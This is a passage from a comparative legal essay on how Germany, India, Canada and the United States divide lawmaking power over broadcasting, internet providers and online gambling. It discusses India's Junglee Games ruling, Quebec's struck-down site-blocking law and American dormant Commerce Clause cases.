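Rules about harmful posts are harder to assign to one level of government. In 2017 the national parliament required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. The government relied mainly on its power to regulate the economy, because the law covered how companies handle complaints. Critics replied that the law's purpose was to control what people could read, which made it media law and a matter for the *Länder*. Both descriptions were accurate, and no court settled the question before parliament repealed most of the law in 2024.

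The line between programming and transmission is hardest to draw for YouTube's recommendations. In 1961 the judges could point to the place where finished pictures left the studio and became a signal. A recommendation system has no such place, because the same software chooses the next video, delivers it and earns advertising money from it. The Court had observed that broadcasters shape opinion partly by deciding what to leave out, which also describes a recommendation system well. But the Court was interpreting Article 5, which it said gives no lawmaking power.

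Both the federal government and the *Länder* now regulate ranking. The *Länder* do so through the treaty, to protect variety of opinion, and have made similar claims over the enforcement of EU AI law. Since 2021, national competition law has let the Federal Cartel Office stop the largest digital companies from favouring their own services. A German court would normally classify such laws by their main purpose. German doctrine has no equivalent of Canada's double aspect, so each rule must fall under one power. A rule that made platforms rank local news sites fairly would protect both competition and variety of opinion, and a court would have to decide which mattered more.

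## Cable television and online games in India

India's Constitution names broadcasting, so nobody there has had to argue, as the lawyers did in *Brislan*, whether radio is like the telephone. Entry 31 of the national list begins with posts and telegraphs, includes broadcasting, and ends with "other like forms of communication". The wording comes almost unchanged from the Government of India Act 1935, which the British Parliament passed a few months before the High Court of Australia decided *Brislan*.

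The closing words have mattered less in India than in Australia, because India's Parliament can usually rely on its residuary power if they don't cover a new service. Indian disputes tend to start when a state passes a law under one of its own entries and someone objects that the law is really about communication.

### Loudspeakers and phone masts

Ajmer, a small state that later became part of Rajasthan, passed an Act in 1952 requiring permits for sound amplifiers. The police prosecuted a man called Chawla for playing his amplifier louder and mounting it higher than his permit allowed. A local court threw out the Act because it thought an amplifier was a broadcasting device and therefore a national subject. In *State of Rajasthan v G. Chawla* (1958) the Supreme Court restored the Act. Justice Mohammad Hidayatullah agreed that an amplifier is a means of communication. But he separated making,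 owning and selling amplifiers from using them to disturb other people, which the states could regulate under their powers over public health and public order.

Hidayatullah looked at the harm the law was meant to prevent, and it did not matter to him that communications equipment caused it. On that approach, a state can regulate much of what people do with communications technology, as long as it does not regulate the technology itself.

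Parliament kept the power to regulate the transmission of television signals. No Indian statute mentioned satellite dishes or cable networks when they spread in the early 1990s, but the Rajasthan High Court held in 1993 that cable operators needed national licences under the telegraph Act of 1885 and the wireless Act of 1933. Parliament passed a cable television Act in 1995.

The states could still tax the equipment. Cities in Gujarat charged property tax on mobile phone masts, and in 2016 the Supreme Court upheld the charge because a mast is a "building" under Entry 49 of the state list, which covers taxes on lands and buildings. Canada's Supreme Court ruled earlier that year that a city could not decide where a mast went. The rulings are compatible because a city can tax a mast without choosing its site.

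### Two taxes on one television service

In India the power to regulate a subject does not include the power to tax it. Justice Nagarathna (2025), in *State of Kerala & Another v. Asianet Satellite Communications Ltd. & Others*, restated this rule, which dates from the 1950s. Taxes have separate entries in the national and state lists, and the concurrent list has none. Entry 31 therefore lets Parliament regulate broadcasting but not tax broadcasters. To tax them, the national government relied on Entry 97, the residuary entry, which covers any tax that the state and concurrent lists do not mention. It introduced a tax on services in 1994 and extended it to broadcasting in 2001.

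Until 2016, Entry 62 allowed the states to tax luxuries, including entertainments, amusements, betting and gambling. The drafters presumably had cinemas and theatres in mind. As people stayed home to watch television, states began to apply the entry to it.

West Bengal taxed cable operators on their receipts. One of them, Purvi Communication, received satellite channels and passed them to smaller operators, who ran the wires into people's homes. It argued that it supplied signals to other businesses and did not entertain anyone. In *State of West Bengal v Purvi Communication* (2005) the Supreme Court upheld the tax, because the signals' only purpose was to entertain viewers.

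In 2013, Madhya Pradesh failed to tax satellite television under a 1936 Act. The Act taxed admission to a "place of entertainment", and a satellite company has no such place. The constitutional entry does not mention a place, so the state could remove this obstacle by amending the Act.

When the Kerala case was decided on 22 May 2025, companies in several states had spent years contesting demands for both taxes. They argued that the court in *Purvi* had overlooked a 1983 ruling on video-game parlours, which described entertainment as something people go to a public place for. Nagarathna replied that the 1983 judges had not fully defined the word. She said "entertainments" needs a broad meaning because people now find entertainment at home, on a phone or on a smart watch. She read the word by function, much as Chief Justice Latham had read "other like services", and kept *Purvi* in force.

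She then divided the companies' business into two activities. The first is sending a signal to the subscriber, a service that Parliament may tax. The second is entertainment, which the states may tax. It begins when the set-top box and its viewing card decode the signal, because at that point the subscriber has something to watch. She concluded that the taxes did not overlap "in fact or in law".

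The West German judges of 1961 drew a similar line between signals and programmes, but they placed it where the programme left the studio and gave a different legislature power to regulate each side. Canada's Chief Justice Laskin refused to draw any line within a cable system because he thought the public received a single service. Nagarathna's division is odd in a way the other two approaches are not, because the same company supplies the signal and the box, and the viewer pays one subscription for both.

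### Aspect theory and its critics

Indian lawyers call the reasoning behind the two taxes *aspect theory*. It descends from an 1883 Privy Council appeal about liquor licensing in Ontario, the origin of Canada's double aspect doctrine. India's Supreme Court adopted the language of aspects in 1989, when hotels challenged a national tax on guests' spending at expensive hotels. The hotels argued that this was a tax on luxuries, which only the states had the power to impose. The Court answered that spending money is one aspect of a hotel stay and enjoying luxury is another.

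Nagarathna wrote that the application of aspect theory in India lacked clarity, and that the theory has no relevance, as such, to whether a legislature had the power to pass a law. In Canada, double aspect helps to answer that question. In India, she said, a court first uses pith and substance to place the taxing statute under an entry. Aspect theory then helps only to decide whether the company's activity contains the thing that the statute taxes. The difference arises because two Indian legislatures can never have the power to tax the same subject, whereas under Canadian doctrine both levels of government are expected to deal with the same facts.

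This is a tidy scheme, but I doubt that the two stages stay apart in practice.

Nagarathna accepted that Parliament cannot use the residuary entry to tax a subject that the state list already covers. The national tax is therefore valid only if taxing a television broadcast differs from taxing entertainment, which depends on accepting her division of the service into two. Critics of pith and substance have always objected that the way a court describes the subject determines who has the power over it.

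The theory also does not limit the number of aspects. A cinema ticket pays for a seat, a projection service and a film. If the signal and the picture are separate subjects, the seat, projection and film could be too, and a company could owe a different tax on each. The Court's safeguard is to distinguish the event that triggers a tax from the amount on which a government calculates it. Two taxes can use the same subscription fee as their measure if different events trigger them. This works as a drafting rule, but a company can still pay two taxes on the same money.

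The Supreme Court was stricter in an earlier ruling. In 2006, when telephone companies disputed state sales tax on SIM cards, it refused to let aspect theory bring the value of a telephone service into the price of goods. That suggests each government should tax only the value of its own part of a transaction, but a monthly television bill seems hard to divide that way.

These tax disputes have mattered less in practice since a 2016 constitutional amendment gave Parliament and the states a shared power to tax goods and services and limited Entry 62 to entertainment taxes collected by local bodies. The Kerala ruling mostly decided who owed what for earlier years. A shared tax also gives both governments some of the money, but the power to ban is harder to share because they cannot both decide whether people may play cards for money.

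### Rummy on a phone

Since 1867 Indian gambling statutes have generally exempted games of "mere skill". In 1967 the Supreme Court classed rummy, a card game in which players collect sets and sequences, as mainly a game of skill. Companies later built large businesses on online rummy, poker and fantasy sports, in which customers pick a team of real players and score points based on their performance. One rummy company told the Supreme Court that it took a commission of about 7 to 10 per cent of the money players brought to the table.

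In 2021 Tamil Nadu and Karnataka amended their old gambling laws to cover these companies. *State of Tamil Nadu & Ors. v. Junglee Games India Pvt. Ltd* (Pardiwala and Mahadevan, 2026) describes the amendments. Tamil Nadu, which had linked online games to debts and suicides, redefined "gaming" in its 1930 Act to include betting "in person or in cyber space". It also made betting online on rummy, poker or any other game an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. The exemption for games of skill no longer applied to games played for money.

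Karnataka dealt more directly with the problem that had defeated Madhya Pradesh. Its Police Act of 1963 punished people who kept a "common gaming house", meaning a building, tent, vehicle or other place with gaming equipment in it. The legislature extended "place" to cover virtual platforms and mobile apps, and "instruments of gaming" to cover computers, software and the internet, so an app could count as a gaming house. It also removed the protection for betting by people taking part in a game of skill.

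A legislature can define "place" however it likes in its own Act, but the definition cannot enlarge the legislature's powers. The companies therefore went to court over Entry 34 of the state list, which consists of the words "Betting and gambling".

### The High Courts rule against the states

The Madras High Court struck down Tamil Nadu's amendments in August 2021, and the Karnataka High Court struck down the main parts of Karnataka's in February 2022. Both courts read "betting and gambling" in Entry 34 as a single phrase. Judges had long treated gambling as staking money on chance, and both courts thought "betting" took its meaning from "gambling". On this reading, Entry 34 let the states legislate about betting on games of chance but not on games of skill.

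They relied on two 1957 Supreme Court rulings about prize competitions run by a promoter called Chamarbaugwala, and on a 1996 ruling about horse racing. In 1957 the Court said that a competition is of a gambling nature unless success depends to a substantial degree on skill, and that the Constitution protects skill competitions as a business. In 1996 it held that racing is a game of skill and that betting on it was not "gaming" under two Tamil Nadu Acts.

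The Karnataka judges also said that a game of skill does not become a game of chance when people play it online, and that the state had invented a "medium-based" form of regulation. The Madras judges were a little more cautious. They accepted that Tamil Nadu might have had some power under other entries, such as public order, but held that a complete ban was out of proportion to the harm.

Tamil Nadu tried again. It appointed a committee under a retired judge, K. Chandru, and surveyed more than 200,000 schoolteachers about the effect of online games on pupils. It also asked the public for its views, and 10,708 of the 10,735 emails it received supported a total ban, though this is weak evidence of public opinion because the respondents chose themselves. The committee had a better technical argument that a game of skill played at a table might not be a game of skill online. The developer of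 an online card game writes the program that shuffles the cards, players cannot tell whether an opponent is a person or a bot, and nobody had a reliable way to audit the servers.

The new Act created a regulator for online games and classified rummy and poker as games of chance. In November 2023 the Madras High Court struck out that classification too, and the state appealed again.

### How the Supreme Court read "betting and gambling"

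Justices J. B. Pardiwala and R. Mahadevan heard the appeals together and ruled for both states on 27 May 2026. They held mainly that an activity is betting and gambling once players stake money on an uncertain result, whether the game depends on skill or luck. Entry 34 therefore covers it.

They began with the drafters' debates. On 2 September 1949 a member of the Constituent Assembly, H. V. Kamath, complained that the Bombay government wanted to ban "even a harmless game like rummy". T. T. Krishnamachari replied that Bombay objected to the high stakes, which turned the game into gambling, and that its power came from the entry on betting and gambling. This evidence is unusually direct, because few courts fitting a modern business under an old entry have found the drafters discussing the same card game.

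Other members wanted to delete the entry because they thought it would make gambling respectable. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, explained that deletion would defeat their purpose, because the provinces would lose control of gambling and the subject would pass to the national government under the residuary entry.

Pardiwala and Mahadevan made a second, looser argument about the word "and". The lists contain many pairs, such as "Stock exchanges and futures markets", and it would be absurd to let Parliament regulate only those stock exchanges that deal in futures. The comparison is fair but limited, because the High Courts had relied less on "and" than on the placement of "betting" beside "gambling" and on decades of case law about what gambling means.

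The judges gave much more space to the old precedents. In their view, both 1957 cases concerned newspaper competitions that were mostly guesswork, with an entry fee that served as the stake, and not betting on a game of skill. The 1957 Court had thought that a few expert statisticians might forecast future events with skill, but that for most entrants in a forecasting competition the forecast was "nothing better than a shot at a hidden target". Pardiwala and Mahadevan applied the phrase to fantasy cricket, adding that even the best AI prediction models cannot forecast a match with precision. They explained the 1996 racing case by noting that the statutes then in force exempted games of skill, an exemption Tamil Nadu and Karnataka had since removed.

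This was a bold ruling for two judges, because a bench of five had decided the 1957 cases, a bench of three had decided the racing case, and a smaller bench cannot overrule a larger one. Pardiwala and Mahadevan said they were correcting a misreading that had lasted seventy years. Their account of what the old cases decided is defensible, but it leaves out how heavily legislatures and High Courts had relied on the wider reading.

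The judges said that the medium is irrelevant and only the stake matters, but this fits badly with one of their reasons for not applying the racing case. That case had protected betting inside a racing club on the day of the race, where the club could control it, and the judges said there is "no enclosure in the virtual world". If the medium is irrelevant, the missing enclosure should be too. The better reading is that the medium had no bearing on whether Entry 34 applied but helped to explain why the states had acted.

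The judges also had to say which contests fall outside the states' power over gambling, since otherwise a school cricket tournament with an entry fee would be gambling. They held that a tournament is outside Entry 34 if the fee buys only the right to take part and the organiser announces the prize in advance. If the prize depends on what the players staked, the contest is a bet. The fantasy sports federation had told the Court that its contests met the conditions for a tournament, with a standard fee and a prize chart fixed beforehand. The judges still treated fantasy sports as betting because most customers choose teams on "gut feeling". That reason depends on how skilful the players are, which the judges had said did not matter.

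### Entry 31 and games that cross state lines

Another of the companies' arguments bears most directly on new technologies. Mukul Rohatgi, for the fantasy sports federation, said that fantasy platforms depend on the internet for every important part of their operation, and that the internet is a form of communication under Entry 31. He added that the platforms run across state borders, which would place them under Parliament's power over trade between states in Entry 42, and that if neither entry applied, Parliament's residuary power would. He also argued that separate state laws would produce chaos for any company serving the whole country. Aryama Sundaram, for the All India Gaming Federation, argued that Tamil Nadu's amendments were in substance a law about online platforms.

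Kapil Sibal, arguing for Tamil Nadu, replied that the state's entries did not conflict with any national one. He said that even if they overlapped, the Constitution lets the national list prevail only when the two are irreconcilable.

Pardiwala and Mahadevan recorded these arguments and then framed eight questions to decide, none of which mentions Entry 31 or trade between states. Their discussion of "betting and gambling" in Entry 34 does not address Entry 31, and it cites Entry 42 only as an example of how the drafters used the word "and". They upheld the state laws, so the companies' argument must have failed, but the discussion does not explain why.

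The judges quoted a 2024 case on industrial alcohol, in which a nine-judge bench said that courts should read every entry widely, with two exceptions. One exception is that courts should read an entry narrowly where a wide reading would make entries in different lists overlap. The companies said a wide reading would cause such an overlap here, but the judges adopted the rule without testing whether the exception applied.

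The states could have answered the Entry 31 argument fairly easily by citing *Chawla*, because they were regulating what people did with a phone, as Ajmer had regulated what people did with a loudspeaker. An online rummy player uses the internet much as a 1950s bettor used the post. Canadian courts reached a different result on Quebec's attempt to block gambling websites, but that law required internet providers to do the blocking.

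The Supreme Court had already decided in 1957 whether a state could tax a competition run from another state. Chamarbaugwala's company printed its crossword competition in a Bangalore newspaper and collected entries and fees through agents in other states, including Bombay. The Court held that Bombay could tax the competition because so much of what the entrants did took place there. Pardiwala and Mahadevan repeated these facts in 2026, but only to show that the entrants had paid a fee. On the 1957 approach, Tamil Nadu can apply its law to people playing in Chennai wherever the company keeps its servers, although enforcing it against a company abroad is a separate question.

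The 1957 Court's holding that gambling is not trade in the constitutional sense also weakens the argument from interstate trade. Pardiwala and Mahadevan relied on that holding to deny the companies any right to do business. If online rummy for money is not trade, it is difficult to call it trade between states.

### Public order

The judges held that the states also had power under Entry 1 of the state list, which covers public order, and spent about a quarter of the judgment on this point. Indian courts had traditionally separated public order from ordinary law and order, so a riot that disturbed the life of the community was a matter of public order but a fight between two people was not. The companies argued that cheating and addiction harm individuals and so are not matters of public order.

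The Court disagreed and held that public order covers more than riots and violence, according to Shrivastava (2026) in *Why Supreme Court Held State Laws Banning Online Gaming Are Traceable To*. Social or economic upheaval can also threaten public order if it unsettles the ordinary running of society. Tamil Nadu had relied on suicides, family debts and games designed to be addictive. It had also cited a 1977 ruling that upheld a law against forced religious conversion under the same public order entry, without proof of widespread incidents.

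The wider meaning of public order has some support in *Chawla*, where noise was enough, and one heading in the 2026 judgment, "Detriment to tranquility, health, and comfort", recalls that case. But a loudspeaker disturbs everyone within earshot, while gambling debts harm one household at a time and become a public matter only when considered together. Almost any popular product that harms some of its users could meet that description, including social media and high-interest lending apps. The Court could have upheld both laws under Entry 34 alone, so later judges may treat the public order ruling as less secure than the Entry 34 ruling. If they follow it, though, it will give the states far more power than Entry 34 does, because it applies even where nobody stakes anything.

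The companies, led by Junglee Games, a subsidiary of the betting group Flutter, asked the Court to reconsider its May ruling. Tupikova (2026) reported on 28 October in *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions* that the Court had rejected the petitions, so the ruling stands.

### Parliament's ban

By then Parliament had passed its own ban, the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act 2025. The Act prohibits companies from offering or advertising online games for money, whether the games depend on skill or chance, and bars banks from processing the payments. Operators face up to three years in prison, but players commit no offence. The Act encourages e-sports and games without stakes. Companies challenged it in several High Courts within weeks of its passage in August 2025, and the Supreme Court then took over the cases.

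*Junglee Games* strengthened the challengers' argument that Parliament lacked the power. If playing rummy for money is betting, it falls under an entry that belongs to the states alone, and a national law whose main purpose is to forbid it would be outside Parliament's powers, even if a single national rule were sensible. The challengers can also point to the Prize Competitions Act of 1955, the subject of one of the 1957 cases. Parliament passed that national law on gambling competitions only after state legislatures had resolved that it should. The Constitution allows states to hand over a subject in this way, but nobody used the procedure in 2025.

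The national government's case begins with Entry 31, which the ministry responsible for electronics and information technology cited on affidavit, before the 2026 ruling, as the source of its power over online gaming. According to the Act's preamble, platforms operate across state borders and from abroad, where a single state can do little about them. The government can also argue that the ban on payments concerns banking, a national subject, and that a law mainly about online services and payments is valid even if it incidentally affects betting.

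*Chawla* counts against the first of these points, because Hidayatullah's distinction between the equipment and its harmful use would leave a ban on playing for money to the states. Ambedkar's speech counts against any appeal to the residuary power, because he told the Assembly that gambling would fall to the national government only if the drafters left the entry out. The payments argument is stronger, but it supports the rules for banks better than the prison terms for operators. The government's best hope may be the exception that the 2026 judges quoted but did not take up. Under it, the Court could read "betting and gambling" more narrowly for services that exist only online if a wide reading conflicts with national powers over communication and trade.

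Both sides have also changed position. In *Junglee Games*, two industry federations argued that online gaming fell under Parliament's lawmaking power. Industry challengers who claim that Parliament lacked the power to pass the 2025 Act must argue the opposite. The national tax authorities, who wanted to tax online stakes as gambling, had argued alongside the states that playing any game for stakes is gambling. That classification helps the national government collect tax, but it also places the subject under the states' lawmaking power.

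According to SahilOnline's *SC to hear pleas challenging new online gaming law*, the Court agreed on 5 August 2026 to hold a final hearing. Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justice Joymalya Bagchi told the lawyers, including the Solicitor General, to complete their written arguments before then. They also agreed to hear a public interest group that wants the government to enforce the law more strictly. The group had given the Court a list of 2,000 apps that it said still offered betting, some of them disguised as social games or e-sports. News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

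If the courts uphold the national Act, the bans in Tamil Nadu and Karnataka can remain in force, because a company can comply with all of them by not offering the games. The national Act would conflict with the laws of states that allow the games, such as Nagaland, which has licensed online games of skill under an Act of 2015. Those licences would become worthless. If the courts strike the national Act down, Nagaland can go on issuing licences, but licensed companies will still have to exclude players in Tamil Nadu and Karnataka.

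## Internet laws in Canada and the United States

The Indian states that won *Junglee Games* aimed their gambling bans at the companies that took the bets. Quebec also wanted to keep its residents off unlicensed gambling sites, but it ordered internet providers to block the sites, and the courts held that a province cannot do that. In the United States, Congress can regulate nearly everything that happens online, so lawyers mostly argue about what a state may do when Congress has passed no law.

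### Quebec's list of gambling sites

Canada's Criminal Code forbids most gambling but lets provincial governments run lotteries, and the provinces have taken this to include online casinos for their own residents. In 2010 Quebec announced an online casino, Espacejeux, to be run by its lottery corporation, Loto-Québec. The finance minister said it would win players back from sites outside the province. The directors of Quebec's eighteen regional public health branches warned that it would increase gambling. French, Tardif and colleagues (2021), in *A Governmentality of Online Gambling*, cite research showing that most online gamblers stayed with unregulated sites.

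In May 2016 the legislature tried again, adding blocking rules to the Consumer Protection Act through an omnibus budget Act. Loto-Québec would list the sites it considered illegal, and the province's gambling regulator would pass the list to internet providers, who would have thirty days to block every site on it. Loto-Québec, itself a gambling business, could therefore decide which of its competitors Quebecers could reach. Under the bill as introduced, a first offence could cost a provider up to $100,000, according to Geist (2015), a Canadian law professor.

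An association of wireless companies sued that July. Section 36 of the Telecommunications Act forbids a carrier to "control the content" of what it carries for the public without approval from the national regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC). The CRTC (2016) said that a provincial law did not in itself justify blocking a site, so a provider would still need the CRTC's approval. It left the constitutional question to the courts.

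A national law prevails over a conflicting provincial one, so the judges could have stopped there. But section 36 let providers ask for permission, and a provider that got it could have obeyed both laws. The companies went further and argued that Quebec had never had the power to pass the blocking rules.

### Why power over gambling was not enough

Quebec had a reasonable case in theory. Provinces regulate consumer contracts and much of public health, and they run the only legal lotteries. The provincial government said that illegal sites endangered consumers, especially young people, and that the law protected them.

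Justice Pierre Nollet of Quebec's Superior Court struck down the main provision in July 2018. He called the provision's link to consumer protection "superficial, if not opportunistic", as translated in the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's note *A Province Cannot Compel Internet Service Providers to Block Access to Websites*. In extracts published in Geist's (2018) *Court Rules Quebec Plan for Mandated ISP Blocking of Online Gambling Sites*, he said the law governed online gambling through internet providers, which no provincial power allowed. He placed it under the exclusive national powers over telecommunications and criminal law, and added that blocking signals infringed freedom of expression.

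Nollet also refused to apply the double aspect doctrine. Dickinson Wright's *Attorney General of Quebec v. Canadian Wireless Telecommunications Association* (2021) explains that applying it would have let a province legislate on how a telecommunications network operates, which cases going back to *Toronto v Bell Telephone* had ruled out. Quebec also could not defend the rules as minor provisions supporting a valid Act, because they intruded too far on federal powers.

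The Quebec Court of Appeal agreed on 5 May 2021, in a judgment by Justice Gagnon. Evidence of motive damaged Quebec's case, because government reports and the legislature's debates dwelt on Loto-Québec's revenue more than on problem gambling. The legislature had also put Loto-Québec in charge of administering these few sections, while the Consumer Protection Office administers the rest of the Consumer Protection Act.

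The practical effects also mattered to the judges, who thought it might be impossible to block the sites for Quebecers alone. Providers' networks cross the provincial border, so a block meant for Quebec would also have applied to customers in neighbouring provinces.

No Canadian appeal court had yet decided whether the national or provincial governments regulate internet providers. Gagnon reasoned from the cases on telephones, radio and cable that national power "must logically also extend to the transmission, reception and retransmission of internet signals", as translated in Fasken's *Québec Court of Appeal Strikes Down Provincial Site-blocking Law* (2021). This was an easier step than Chief Justice Laskin's on cable television in 1977, because a local cable company at least had a network within one valley, whereas an internet provider sells a connection to the rest of the world.

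Quebec's revenue motive defeated the consumer protection argument, but it probably did not decide the case. Even if public health officials had drawn up the list and Quebec had closed its own casino, the law would still have controlled which signals carriers carried. Fasken reports that the judges considered it a main defect that the law targeted intermediaries purely as intermediaries, when it could have regulated the gambling sites' business practices. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 2016, when it held that Châteauguay could not choose where Rogers put an antenna, even out of concern for its residents' health.

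On 24 March 2022, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear Quebec's appeal. The same day, Quebec's Court of Appeal ruled for the province in another dispute, this one under the Consumer Protection Act. Prosecutors had brought 364 charges against the telephone company Telus for breaking Quebec's rules on consumer contracts. According to the case summary for the Supreme Court of Canada's *Telus Communication inc. v. Directeur des poursuites criminelles et pénales*, Telus was first acquitted after arguing that the rules impaired the core of national power over telecommunications and conflicted with the purpose of the national Act. The Court of Appeal held that the rules were valid and bound Telus, even though the CRTC had deliberately left rates to the market. The Supreme Court refused to hear Telus's appeal too.

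So a province can control what a telecommunications company promises its customers but not which signals it delivers to them. A passage in the 2021 judgment that was not part of the decision supports this distinction. According to McCarthy Tétrault, the judges separated the internet as a means of communication from the content on it, and suggested that provinces might still regulate defamation and some online contracts.

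Provinces have trouble enforcing their laws against foreign companies. Quebec could lawfully forbid a foreign casino to take bets from its residents, but the casino could ignore the ban, while internet providers with offices in Montreal could not ignore Quebec's orders. The ruling leaves the province with authority over foreign casinos but few ways to enforce it. This is a real drawback, but it doesn't answer the constitutional point, since Canadian courts had long told provinces that a single network needs a single regulator. Provinces can still seek court orders against the casinos themselves. In 2025, a Manitoba court ordered Bodog, an online casino run from abroad, to stop serving people in that province.

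Canadian courts can still order internet providers to block websites. Three weeks after Quebec lost in 2021, the Federal Court of Appeal upheld an order under the national Copyright Act that required providers to block sites distributing pirated television. It held that providers did not need the CRTC's approval to obey the order. Providers may therefore have to block pirate sites with the same technical measure that Quebec could not require them to use against online casinos.

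### Providers that only carry traffic

The 2021 ruling treated internet providers as carriers, as the Supreme Court had described them in a 2012 case about funding for Canadian culture.

Groups representing actors, directors and writers had asked the CRTC to charge internet providers a levy and spend it on Canadian online programmes. The CRTC decided against a levy but referred the question of whether providers came under the Broadcasting Act to the Federal Court of Appeal. The Act defines broadcasting as "any transmission of programs" by telecommunication for reception by the public. The CRTC had already found that programmes sent over the internet, even on demand, could be broadcasting, so the remaining question was who was broadcasting them.

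In the Federal Court of Appeal (2010), Justice Marc Noël accepted that the definition, read alone, could include a company that merely supplied the connection. He rejected that reading because the Act's purpose is to promote Canadian talent and expression, and a provider can do nothing for either. Its routers read the address on each packet of data and send it on, whether it holds text or a film. Noël relied on an 1891 Supreme Court decision about a telephone company, which held that the person who "breathes into the instrument" transmits the message, while the owners of the wires are "utterly ignorant" of it.

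In response, the cultural groups cited *Capital Cities* and *Dionne*, the 1977 cable cases in which Laskin had treated everything between the station and the viewer's set as one system. Noël thought those cases settled less than the groups claimed. Nobody in *Capital Cities* doubted that cable companies were broadcasting, and the judges had to decide only which legislature could regulate them. At the time, there was also no Telecommunications Act under which a mere carrier could be classified.

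All nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld Noël's decision on 9 February 2012, in *Alliance of Canadian Cinema, Television & Radio Artists v. Bell Aliant*. They held that internet providers are not broadcasters when they only give access to content, because they take no part in choosing, creating or packaging it. *ISPs not broadcast undertakings says Supreme Court* (Sookman, 2012) reprints the judges' short reasons.

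Parliament had passed both the Broadcasting Act and the Telecommunications Act, so the ruling moved no power between governments. The line between signals and programmes decided only which national statute applied, whereas in West Germany it decided which legislature was in charge. Noël wrote that the ruling depended on providers' neutral role and that a court would have to look again if that role changed. A company that offers access and also picks, ranks or bundles programmes would be in a weaker position. In 2023, Parliament extended the Broadcasting Act to streaming services, which do choose programmes.

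### Congress and the radio waves

American courts hardly had to argue over whether radio was like the telegraph. In 1928 Congress told the Federal Radio Commission to share broadcasting facilities fairly among the states. The Commission found that Illinois had more than its share and Indiana less, so it gave a station in Gary, Indiana, a frequency that two Chicago stations had been using. The Chicago owners challenged the decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the Commission in *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Brothers Bond & Mortgage Co.* (1933).

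The owners disputed the Commission's authority and complained about the loss of their investment. They did not dispute Congress's power over radio, and Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes dealt with it in passing. "No state lines divide the radio waves," he wrote, so national regulation was essential. National power over radio divided the judges in Canada's radio reference and in *Brislan*. Because the U.S. Constitution refers to "Commerce" among the states and names no means of communication, American courts did not have to decide whether radio counted as a "telegraph".

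Congress's power grew much wider after 1937, when the Supreme Court began to accept national laws on local activities that, taken together, substantially affect trade between states. The Court has since set limits, as in 1995, when it struck down a national ban on carrying guns near schools. Those limits rarely matter for the internet, which courts treat as a channel or instrument of interstate commerce.

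The wording of a statute can still matter. In 2007 a federal appeals court reversed a conviction for possessing illegal images because the statute required movement "in interstate commerce", and prosecutors had shown only that the defendant used the internet, not that the files had crossed a state line. Congress amended the statute the following year to cover anyone who used a facility of interstate commerce, which required no constitutional amendment.

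### When Congress has passed no law

In *Pensacola*, Waite left open how far Florida could have regulated the telegraph if Congress had done nothing. In Canada, Parliament's power over a national subject is exclusive, so a province may not regulate the subject itself even if Parliament never does. Congress's power over commerce is not exclusive in this sense, and states may legislate on interstate trade until Congress displaces their laws. But the Supreme Court has long held that the commerce power by itself also limits the states, an implied limit called the *dormant Commerce Clause*.

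The Court explained the idea in 1852, in a case about a Pennsylvania law on ships' pilots in the port of Philadelphia. It said some subjects need one national rule, while others, such as harbour pilots, suit different local rules. Over the next century and a half, the judges developed more specific tests. Laws that favour a state's own businesses over those of other states almost always fail. An even-handed law normally stands unless its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, a test called *Pike* balancing after a 1970 case.

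The Court has applied the limit most readily to transport. In 1959 it struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks, because Arkansas required straight ones and a truck driving through both states would have had to change them on the way.

Several cases from the 1980s also seemed to forbid states from controlling business outside their borders, even through laws that treated everyone alike. This rule against *extraterritorial* laws became the obvious basis for challenging state internet laws, since almost anything posted online is visible in every state.

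### A New York law on indecent messages

In 1996 New York made it a crime to send sexual material "harmful to minors" to a minor by computer. The American Library Association, civil liberties groups and several online businesses challenged the law, and in June 1997 Judge Loretta Preska blocked it in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*.

Preska compared the internet to a railway or a highway. She reasoned that New York was in effect legislating for California, because a New York prosecutor could charge a Californian for posting something lawful in California. The state argued that its law covered only messages within New York, but she found no such limit in the text. She also doubted that such a limit would help, because an email between two New Yorkers might pass through computers outside the state.

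She then weighed the law's burdens against its benefits. Protecting children was a proper aim, but much of the material came from abroad, where New York could not prosecute. The law would also lead cautious people everywhere to censor themselves. Finally, she held that the internet was one of the subjects that need a single national rule, because if every state wrote its own, a person posting a picture would have to obey the strictest.

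Preska's reasoning depended on how the internet worked in 1997. She found that it was "wholly insensitive to geographic distinctions" and that people who posted material had no practical way to know where their readers were or to keep out readers from one state. Truckers, by contrast, could avoid Illinois's mudguard law by driving around the state.

Federal appeals courts followed her in cases about similar laws in New Mexico, Vermont and Virginia. The appeals court in the Vermont case predicted in 2003 that judges would soon treat the internet as a subject that needs one uniform rule. A Pennsylvania case from 2004 is the nearest American match to Quebec's. The state had required internet providers to block child pornography sites that its attorney general identified. Providers trying to block fewer than 400 sites had also cut off more than a million innocent ones that shared their numerical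 addresses. The judge struck down the law for violating free speech, and also under the commerce limit, because providers could not confine the blocks to Pennsylvania. Quebec's judges noticed the same spillover but used it to classify the law, while the American judge used it to measure the law's burden on interstate commerce.

### How later courts narrowed Pataki

Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes made the best-known criticism of *Pataki* in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2001). They pointed out that state laws routinely affect people in other states. A factory that redesigns its product to satisfy one large state, for example, usually sells the new design everywhere. If any effect outside the state made a law invalid, few laws on products or pollution would survive. They also questioned the assumption that websites could not tell where their visitors were, and their point grew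 stronger as software that estimates a user's location spread.

State courts had already begun to uphold laws on unwanted email. Washington State's attorney general sued Jason Heckel, an Oregon man who sent at least 100,000 messages a week advertising a booklet on making money online. State law banned misleading subject lines in messages to people the sender knew, or had reason to know, lived in Washington. The state's supreme court upheld the law in 2001, reasoning that no state required senders to mislead people, so Heckel could obey every state's law by being truthful. In 2003 Congress settled most of the remaining dispute with a national law on commercial email, which displaced state rules except those against deception.

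Washington's court took the same approach to gambling in 2010. The state had made online gambling a crime, and Lee Rousso, a lawyer who played poker, argued that the ban burdened interstate trade and that the state should license the sites instead. The judges unanimously upheld the ban because it treated local and outside operators alike and a site could comply by refusing players from Washington. Washington could therefore ban online gambling, as Tamil Nadu did. The case did not concern a duty on internet providers.

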